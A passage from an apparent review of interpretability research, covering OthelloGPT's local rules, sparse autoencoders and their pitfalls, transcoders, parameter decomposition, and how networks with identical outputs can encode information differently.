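The network seems to predict legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a particular move legal. For 75.2 per cent of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected that pattern or a small group including it. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the probability by 15 points, so the neurons there normally lower it. They may do this because training on random games rewards giving every legal move the same probability.

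The report contrasts this "bag" of rules with a short, general algorithm. One reader objected that the contrast may be misleading, since an ordinary program that checks for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a short description can generate all of OthelloGPT's rules, they may amount to one algorithm carried out in parallel. The evidence doesn't settle this, nor does it rule out that the network has also learned a more compact method.

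The local rules bear on what a code should match because the network represents the board accurately without computing it by playing through the game. A probe that finds the right board doesn't show how the network computed it, so it gives little indication of which unusual positions will cause errors. Later work looks for more of this structure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to search for neurons that follow rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats a square's location and its owner as separate parts of the code, rather than fitting an unrelated probe to every square. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) examines how the network's activations respond to violations of the rules.

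### Hypotheses chosen in advance

Successful edits confirmed that the Othello network used the information. But the non-linear edits worked almost as well as the linear ones, so their success didn't reveal that the researchers had chosen awkward labels. Someone found the simpler description only by trying the labels "mine" and "yours".

Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. An investigator could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and they think the choice may depend on the observer. The computation standard gives a better answer, squared distance, because Newton's law divides by that quantity and a network that does the same uses the square. But to apply this standard, the investigator would first have to know what the network does with the neuron's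 output.

Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty. They began with only probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they were looking for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also didn't expect the width to be stored only at line breaks. They found the right quantities after breaking the activations into a large dictionary of features, and even then dozens of features looked alike until the team tested them on artificially wrapped text. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit their curves because they already knew the order of the days, months, letters and ages. They don't yet have a way to fit a curve for something like flattery, whose possible values nobody can list in order.

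There are also few examples, and most involve small networks. The addition networks have one to four layers, and OthelloGPT has 25 million parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger, but Gurnee and colleagues traced only one of its abilities. They left open how it combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens. They chose a task that the model does well and that is common in training text, and they suspect this is why the mechanism was so clear. Abilities that a model has learned less thoroughly may have messier codes.

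## Splitting activations or weights into parts

Researchers who trace a computation usually have to guess its variables first, and they can guess badly, as they did with "black" and "white" in Othello. Some methods instead split a network automatically into thousands of small parts, and people work out afterwards what the parts do. These methods still need a rule for choosing among the possible splits, and that rule largely determines which standard the parts can meet. A rule based only on how compactly the parts describe the activations may pick out patterns in the data that the network never uses. The method comes closer to the computation standard if it also tests the parts by removing some and checking the output.

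### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the activations it receives. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, and so on, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, contains one direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

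where b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves over millions of activations to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term measures the error, and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths at each token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used k = 32 and a hidden layer 64 times as wide as the activations. For activations of 512 numbers, that gives 32,768 features, of which about 32 are active at a time. Researchers then collect the text on which each feature is most active, and often have a language model write a short description of the feature.

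This objective does not depend on what the network does next. If two networks had the same activations at one layer, an autoencoder would learn the same features for both, even if their later layers used those activations differently.

### A curve that the network ignores

The central complaint of a January 2025 Apollo Research post by Chughtai, Bushnaq and colleagues is that a method that studies each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

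To put numbers on their example of a network that ignores a curve in its data, suppose a network computes x + 2y and treats x and y as unrelated. Every (x, y) pair in its data lies on a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder with eight features would probably assign each feature to one arc of the circle, because it would then need only one or two features to represent each point. The arcs describe the data well, but the network's computation doesn't use them.

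One reader of the post replied that interventions can separate used from unused structure, which is right if the intervention is well chosen. The feature for the arc at 45° is the direction (0.71, 0.71), and adding it to the activation raises the output by 2.12. This doesn't prove that the network uses the arc, because the network would respond to almost any direction. A better test is to move the point off the circle, to (1, 1). The network returns 3, as it should if the two numbers are unrelated, so the circle plays no part in the calculation.

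An autoencoder can also find the wrong features when the network does use the curve. In the post's example, a network represents a curve in ten dimensions with 100 directions, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and finely on a few stretches that matter to its task. An autoencoder with 500 features might cut the same curve into 500 short segments. Both sets describe the curve, but most of the autoencoder's features don't match the network's directions. The Apollo team found such a set of segments in GPT-2 small, where the position of a token in the text traces out a curve.

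### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The directions for red, blue, square and circle have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. An autoencoder with four features can reconstruct every activation perfectly in two ways. It can learn the four directions, so that a red square activates "red" and "square" at strength 1 each. Or it can learn one feature for each colour-shape combination, so that a red square activates only "red square", at strength √2 (about 1.41).

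The combined dictionary needs one active feature instead of two, which reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined dictionary, although no later layer uses "red square" as a unit.

The preference can reverse in larger spaces, as was acknowledged in a reply to a comment on the post. Suppose there are nine colours and nine shapes, with three of each present at a time. A dictionary of 18 separate features would have six active, while a dictionary of 81 combinations would have nine active, if each combination is active whenever its colour and its shape are both present. A well-tuned autoencoder would learn colours and shapes separately. But the network might still use the 81 combinations, perhaps because they make its next step easier. The autoencoder would learn the sparser dictionary whichever one the network uses, so the result isn't evidence about what the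 network uses.

Some readers thought this was a minor drawback. An investigator who has "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects on later layers to get the effect of "red". It is also useful to know that a network represents redness and squareness at all, even if it divides them differently. The authors replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error. Anyone could recover the network's features from the neurons by studying how later layers combine them, but a decomposition is supposed to make that study unnecessary.

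The readers' point seems right for someone who only wants to know what information a network contains. It matters less to someone who wants to edit the network or predict its errors. The point also assumes that people can read the autoencoder's features, and that what they read comes from the network.

### Ten neurons that square a number

A network can also produce structure that it never uses. Suppose that ten neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The next step calculates

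ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2 ReLU(x − 9).

If x is 3, the neurons' activations are 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, and the result is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The result is exactly x² for every whole number from 0 to 10, and within 0.25 of x² in between. The next step uses only the activations' component along one direction in the ten-dimensional space, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). The activations also vary in the nine perpendicular directions, but that variation has no effect on later steps. Nothing about training an autoencoder on the ten neurons favors the direction that does.

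One reader pointed out that the gradient reveals it immediately. The gradient measures how much the output changes when each neuron changes slightly, and here it is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2, …, 2). This supports the post's recommendation, because the gradient contains information about the next step that the activations lack.

In this small example, the next step's weights also reveal the direction. It may be harder to find in real layers. The post describes a hypothetical layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons per function, so the average neuron helps compute 20 of them. An autoencoder's features might each be active during one recognisable task but still miss the direction that later layers use. The features would then look meaningful but interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

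In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, a network that draws animals on request might first look up fifty measurements, such as neck length, and then draw from those numbers alone. An autoencoder trained on the drawing stage might return "giraffe" and "elephant" as features, because only a few animals appear at a time, even though that stage computes only with the measurements.

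### Dictionaries for random networks

We can't tell from these thought experiments how often real autoencoders go wrong. One way to check is to train autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues did with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activate the feature.

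For the largest model, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector. Among the smallest models, trained networks scored higher than random ones.

The features differed more than the scores. In random networks, they tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, at every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they stand for more abstract properties. Random networks may have token-specific features because most words are rare, so the input is already sparse, and random weights preserve that pattern. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain but shows almost nothing about what the network learned. Readability alone therefore can't show that a feature belongs to the network's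 computation, though this result doesn't make the features of trained networks spurious.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the autoencoder instead. When the encoder or the feature directions were fixed at random values, the language model performed only modestly worse on the reconstructed activations than on those from a fully trained autoencoder. When training could adjust the random directions slightly, the difference nearly disappeared. Probes that used five features at a time lost only 3 to 8 per cent of their accuracy with the fixed random parts. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

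### Dictionaries from different runs

If an autoencoder found the network's own list of features, a second run with a different random start should return the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The runs shared only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features. They concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

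The proportion of stable features depends on how researchers define a match and train the autoencoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts two features as matching if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, an angle of less than about 46°. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Longer training helped with 64 or 128 active features but not with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with a ranking score of 0.87, so an investigator can often spot doubtful features without training a second autoencoder.

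Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that different runs can find the same small subspace but split it differently. Unstable features are therefore not simply noise. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The cosine similarity between directions from different runs never exceeds 0.67, so no feature matches at the 0.7 threshold. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Individual unstable features had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

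Whether the results are stable across runs therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the underlying structure. Two runs on the same data could both find the circle in the network that computes x + 2y, even though that network doesn't use it.

### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates a step of the network instead of copying its activations. It takes the input to the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the output. To do this, it uses a wide hidden layer with few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers can then trace effects from feature to feature through the network.

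This brings some of the network's computation into the objective, but a transcoder can still ignore the curve. Suppose a layer only rotates a plane in which all the data lie on a circle. A transcoder could still learn one feature for each arc and rotate the arcs one by one. The Apollo Research post acknowledges that standard transcoders have this weakness. A transcoder may also get the right output in a different way from the original layer, since it is wider and often uses a different kind of neuron.

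### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mostly at the company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which takes the dot product of the activation with a vector v and adds u scaled by the result to the output. There can be more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the rank-one parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

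There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements:

- *Faithfulness to the parameters.* The parts add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality.* As few parts as possible are necessary for any one input.
- *Faithfulness to the mechanism.* The output stays the same when someone removes any combination of the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly.
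- *Simplicity.* Each part does as little as possible. Rank-one parts are already simple, and an extra penalty discourages parts that are necessary for many inputs.

To find such parts, they train a second network to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. They then run the model with the altered matrix

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ, where g ≤ m ≤ 1 for each part.

A part with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder always has importance 0. Training penalizes both high importances and changes in the model's output. Since nobody can try every combination of strengths, the researchers draw some at random and use an automatic search, called adversarial ablation, to find others that change the output as much as possible.

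### Switching unnecessary parts back on

It isn't enough to switch off all the unnecessary parts together and check that the output stays the same, because a lookup table could pass that test. Someone could invent a separate part for every training example, choose it to give the right output for that example alone, and declare all the others unnecessary. The parts would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly on the training data without any connection to how the model works.

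The coloured shapes show how the stricter requirement helps. Suppose a matrix passes on the signals for red, blue, square and circle unchanged. One split has four parts, each copying one signal. Another has a part for each combination of colour and shape. If r and s are the directions for red and square, the part for red squares is ½(r + s)(r + s)ᵀ. It correctly turns a red square into a red square, but it also responds at half strength to a red circle. The table gives the outputs for a red square, with the signals in the order red, blue, square, circle.

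| Split | Necessary parts | Output with only the necessary parts | Output with the other parts switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Combinations | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 |

The combined split looks better if we only switch the other parts off. Switching some of them back on changes the output, so the split fails. The remainder Δ would correct the error, but it also has to be removable. In this example, the combinations score better on an autoencoder's objective, but they don't meet the requirements on weight parts.

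The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both. Researchers could then start by explaining single sentences and gradually build up an account of the whole model.

### A four-layer language model in parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of a large text collection called the Pile. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 of these ended up in use. On average, each token needed 205 of them.

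The parts preserved much, but not all, of the model's behaviour. The model's prediction error on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.84 with the unnecessary parts at random strengths, and to 2.94 with only the necessary parts present. By this measure, the version with only the necessary parts predicted about as well as the original model had after 12 per cent of its training.

Adversarial ablation exposed a larger weakness. The difference between the original and altered models' output probabilities (their KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts ruins the output. The researchers don't demand complete robustness, because a long enough search can combine tiny interferences that would otherwise rarely matter, but they think a decomposition should do much better than this.

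They compared the method with transcoders by replacing the MLPs in all four layers. The weight parts harmed the model's predictions less for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. But they had trained the weight parts on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output. When they matched the training objectives, the advantage disappeared, although the weight parts still performed better when the evaluation differed from the training.

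In another test, a language model had to pick out the only passage in a group that did not activate a particular part. The weight parts did about as well as ordinary transcoders in a comparison that excluded cases where a part's importance was below 0.1.

Transcoders and weight parts differed more clearly when the researchers allowed more units. Transcoders tend to use extra capacity to split broad features into narrower ones, so the number of features in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The number of weight parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the capacity grew eightfold. The researchers' choice of dictionary size is therefore less likely to determine what the weight parts are.

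The parts also show how one mechanism can be spread across attention heads. A pair of parts in the second layer makes tokens attend to the recent past. One part helps compute the queries, and the other helps compute the keys. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts had little effect. One head produces most of this behavior, but both parts have substantial weights in several heads, so studying one head at a time could miss part of the mechanism.

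In another case, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing two parts cut the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. A set of 14 parts predicted the bracket correctly with all the others turned off, but failed completely under adversarial ablation. A similar prediction, after "< u", needed 162 parts when the adversarial search was included. A short explanation can therefore reproduce an answer but leave out much of the computation behind it.

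### Editing an emoticon

Parts of a weight matrix should be useful for editing a model, because researchers can change what a part writes without changing when it is active. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)". They found a part that was active on the first character of an emoticon but hardly anywhere else, even on the same character in other contexts. To make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, they replaced the part's writing direction with the one that promotes the letter "o".

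The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained small additions to the same matrix, a standard technique called LoRA. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby text, but not across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller on both. The researchers acknowledge that they chose an unusually easy case. The experiment shows that they understood the part well enough to predict what changing it would do, but with plenty of examples, ordinary training would still produce a better edit.

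### Tying weight parts to activations

The method has had trouble with larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one matrix in each of three models, along with a method of their own, which they published in September 2026. In their method, every weight part has a partner among the features of the activations, and the part is active exactly when its partner is. With gₖ equal to 1 if feature k is active and 0 otherwise, the matrix's output is approximately

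ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + ….

Training makes ŷ match the real output Wx and also makes the features reconstruct the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. The table gives scores on an odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20. Cao and colleagues included a transcoder because it is a special case of the new method.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
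| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The older method scored close to chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues think this is because it evaluates a part by the model's final output, which gives little guidance about a matrix deep inside the network. But they made these comparisons themselves, and they invented the rival method. Adding their training target to the older method improved its scores only slightly, so their explanation may be incomplete.

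The new method lacks some of what made weight parts attractive. It drops the requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or harmful effects. It is also meant to reproduce the matrix's whole output, which could include directions that no later step uses, like nine of the ten in the squaring example. In editing tests on Qwen, removing parts selected with the new method was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the older method. However, the targets were features from another sparse autoencoder, so the test can't show whether the model uses those features.

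An experiment on GPT-2 small is better evidence. Other researchers had already identified an attention head that helps rule out the repeated name in the task of working out who received the mango. When Cao and colleagues removed two weight parts from this head, its attention pattern largely disappeared.

### Whether there is one right set of parts

Parameter decomposition depends on data as well as weights, because whether a part is necessary depends on the input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 small using two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active parts, and suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. But they warn that when the data involve little of the model, training can build a new, smaller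 circuit from the idle parts that gives the same answers. To make this less likely, they replaced only some layers at a time, so the new parts had to work with the original layers.

A reader of the Apollo Research post argued that even if we know exactly how a network's weights separate A from B, we can't judge whether the network is safe until we know what A and B are. The same weights might be safe with one kind of data and dangerous with another, so a complete account of the computation would still need some connection to the world.

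Even with fixed data, several splits may pass every test. Suppose the network uses one signal for colour, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and one for shape, +1 for square and −1 for circle. A matrix that copies both signals splits into a part for colour and a part for shape, and every input needs both. But it also splits into

½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ.

The first of these parts handles red squares and blue circles, and the second handles red circles and blue squares. The two parts add up to the original matrix. Each input needs only one of them, and the other contributes zero however strongly we switch it on. The requirements therefore favour this split, even if later layers read colour and shape separately. Changing how the network handles colour would require editing both parts.

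Bushnaq and colleagues noticed something similar in practice. Some parts were involved in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along the part's reading direction or against it. They accept that they have no general measure of how simple a part is, and that calling any parts the network's "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that realistic networks have such mechanisms. To decide how robust a decomposition must be, they suggest considering which parts people want to remove, and on which inputs. By that criterion, a decomposition good enough for editing emoticons might not be good enough for predicting how the model behaves on unfamiliar text.

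## Networks that behave alike but encode differently

If two networks give the same output for every input, their task can't explain why their codes differ. Comparing such networks shows how much their codes can vary without changing the outputs, and whether one code is better than another for something the task doesn't test, such as learning something new.

### Many codes for one function

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe all the perfect solutions of a very simple network. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to get its activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix W₂ to get its output. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

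W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x,

because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the output stays the same for every input, but the activations change from W₁x to QW₁x.

Suppose a network receives a direction as two numbers, how far east and how far north it points, and has to return the same two numbers. In the simplest version, both layers copy what they receive. If Q doubles the eastward number and halves the northward one, the second layer has to undo both changes.

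| Input | Original code | Code after Q | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| West | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| North | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| South | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | (0, −1) |

In the original code, north is 1.41 from east and 2 from south. After the change, north is 2.06 from east and only 1 from south, so opposite directions are now nearest neighbours, even though neither network makes any mistakes.

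The original code meets the world standard better if we compare distances. But a linear probe can recover the two numbers equally well from either code, because it can undo the stretching. By the computation standard, the same description fits both networks, since the second layer of each reads an eastward and a northward number.

Networks that give the same answers can differ in their activations by much more than stretching. Braun and colleagues took a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, and chose weights that solved it perfectly and made the items' activations form the outline of an elephant. They also trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its answers on the training set.

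This makes some common comparisons between networks hard to interpret. Researchers often use linear regression to test how well one network's activations predict another's, and take a good prediction as a sign that the two process information similarly. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, the result depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. They also trained a linear decoder on one network's activations, then changed the weights step by step without changing the output, and the decoder soon failed. A monitor that reads activations could fail in the same way after an update that no behavioural test would detect.

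### Why noise narrows the choice

Trained networks rarely develop such arbitrary codes, so something other than the task must favour some codes over others. Braun and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing how well different solutions cope with various difficulties. Neither robustness to input noise nor accuracy on new inputs narrows the choice of code, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged.

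Noise in the weights does narrow it. The second layer multiplies any error in W₁ by W₂, and any error in W₂ multiplies the activations. Large activations and large output weights therefore both make errors worse. If the noise in each layer has a suitable size, the expected error over P inputs is

(|W₁X|² + |W₂|² + c) / 2P,

where X contains all the inputs, |·|² is the sum of the squared entries and c is a constant. For the four directions, the two sums of squares add up to 4 + 2 = 6 in the original network and 8.5 + 4.25 = 12.75 in the stretched one. The lowest possible total is 5.66. Every code that reaches it is the original compass made slightly smaller, perhaps also rotated or reflected.

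In general, robustness to noise in the weights determines how similar the activations for any two inputs are, but it fits the code to the task rather than to the world. If the network had to return only the northward number, the most robust code would omit the eastward number, as the first city network omitted longitude.

Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour robust codes indirectly, for example through penalties on large weights. Their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks. In the network for handwritten digits, they added idle neurons, duplicated existing neurons or rescaled weights without changing its output. These changes didn't affect accuracy on new images until they added noise to the weights. Accuracy then fell faster than in the original network, though duplicated neurons partly averaged out the noise.

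### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption hides a calculation. For example, a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 encrypts a single bit, 0 or 1, with a secret odd number p. It adds the bit to a random multiple of p and a small random even number. Suppose p is 101. Then 714 (7 × 101 + 6 + 1) and 1,217 (12 × 101 + 4 + 1) both stand for 1, while 715 (7 × 101 + 8) stands for 0. To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. To someone without the key, 714 looks almost the same as 715 and quite unlike 1,217.

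A computer can calculate with these numbers without the key. The product of 714 and 1,217 is 868,938, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so it stands for 1, the correct result for "1 and 1". Their sum is 1,931, which leaves a remainder of 12. That remainder is even, so it stands for 0, meaning the two bits are the same. These two operations are enough to build any calculation on bits. Real schemes need enormous numbers, partly because the remainders grow with each step and the answer is wrong once they exceed p.

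A linear probe would find nothing here, and the distances between the encrypted numbers don't correspond to anything in the world. But an intervention would confirm that 714 encodes a bit the calculation uses. If we replace it with 715, the product decrypts to 0 instead of 1, as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted map can find variables in a network that has learned nothing, but here, allowing only linear maps would make us miss variables that are really there. The decryption key is a complicated map, but unlike a contrived one, it doesn't have to be refitted to new inputs.

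Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show what is possible, without claiming that trained networks do anything like it. They note that this encryption is too slow for many practical purposes and suggest that a need for efficient computation may be one reason networks learn simpler codes.

### Two networks that draw one skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network can do. The researchers can also draw each neuron's activations as a picture.

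One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variants by changing the weights of their networks and occasionally adding neurons. Visitors had no fixed goal, and one line of descent happened to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, which had the same architecture but started from random weights, to copy the skull, and the two images look identical. The training used gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error through many small changes to the weights.

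The two networks' neurons look very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry doesn't appear until the output layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, varying a weight only distorted the skull. The researchers chose the paper's examples to show both networks at their best, and they published the complete set.

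Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's code fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, once for each half of the face. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified, factored representation, and compare it to a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

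The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained code might look just as tidy along other axes. They looked at its principal components, and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. Like the weight noise in Braun and colleagues' experiments, these weight changes reveal a difference that no test of the networks' normal outputs could detect.

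The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent caused the difference. People chose which pictures survived as the evolved network developed, and symmetry appeared among its ancestors long before anything like a skull did. The trained network was given only the finished image. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with the fixed goal of reproducing Picbreeder images, and it produced more bloated networks than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the lack of a fixed goal matters more than the algorithm. Their evidence covers only a few pictures, and people have to judge which changes to a skull are meaningful.

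### What was tested and what was conjectured

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured codes to cause trouble in three areas:

- *Generalisation.* A network may apply a general rule only in the contexts where it learned it, and fail where training examples are scarce.
- *Creativity.* A network that treats the two sides of a face separately would find it hard to produce a new face.
- *Continued learning.* If a network does arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, learning a better method in calculus won't help with physics.

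The skull networks provide direct evidence only about how a picture changes when the weights change. This is somewhat relevant to creativity and learning, since learning consists of changing weights, but any further conclusions about either are conjecture.

For large models, the evidence is mostly odd behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Its image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Separate machinery for each case would explain these failures, but they could have other causes. For example, a model that has learned to write grammatical sentences may be less likely to insert words that don't fit.

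GPT-4 no longer had GPT-3's trouble with animals. Kumar and colleagues say that its arithmetic may have become unified, or that it may have learned enough separate rules to cover the gaps. Because either is possible, neither good nor bad behaviour can settle whether a code is fractured.

Work on smaller networks shows that gradient descent doesn't always produce entangled codes. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained this way encoded beliefs about each part of their data source separately, sometimes more neatly than the data justified. The local rules in OthelloGPT, however, look fractured, although a compact algorithm might generate them.

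Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, offers a theoretical reason why networks that behave alike might often encode differently. Training for prediction alone can't distinguish codes that fit the observations equally well, even if they would respond differently when somebody edits one mechanism. The matrix Q is a simple case. Thomas leaves experiments to later work.

### Training a network to be regular

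If regular codes help networks generalise, encouraging regularity during training should improve their performance. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested this with a second network that they call a unified factored organizer. It is an autoencoder that squeezes the main network's activations through a few numbers and tries to rebuild them. The main network's training minimizes

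L = L_task + λL_rebuild,

where L_rebuild measures how badly the organizer rebuilds the activations and λ sets how much that counts. The main network therefore has to solve its task with activations that are easy to compress. It can't simply make them smaller, because the procedure rescales them first. The organizer itself learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones, and the main network would have no reason to change them.

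A network trained in this way to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder developed visibly more regular neurons. For a quantitative test, the researchers used grokking, in which a network fits its training examples quickly but solves new ones only much later. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 fit its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new ones. It was trained with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights and is known to speed up grokking. Adding the best version of the organizer cut the median number of steps needed to reach that accuracy by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the organizer could cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100.

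This study comes closer than the one on skulls to testing whether the code makes a difference, because the researchers changed the training in order to change the code, and the network generalised sooner. But the large speed-ups are for the fastest version, and they count only the transformer's steps, not those spent training the organizer. Modular division also has a very regular solution, so the method should do well on it. Sheppard and colleagues leave open how the method would affect large language models. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both studies, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

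Kumar and colleagues also asked for a code that represents separately the ways the world is likely to vary, which a regular, compressible code may not do. They warn that the most compact code for a skull may have no separate control for winking or opening the mouth.

### Whether good networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much more optimistic view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of something more fundamental. They argued that as networks become larger and more capable, their codes become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network has learned from pictures and another from text. One reason they gave is that fewer codes work well enough for many tasks than for a few. If they are right, making networks more capable also brings their codes closer to the world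 standard.

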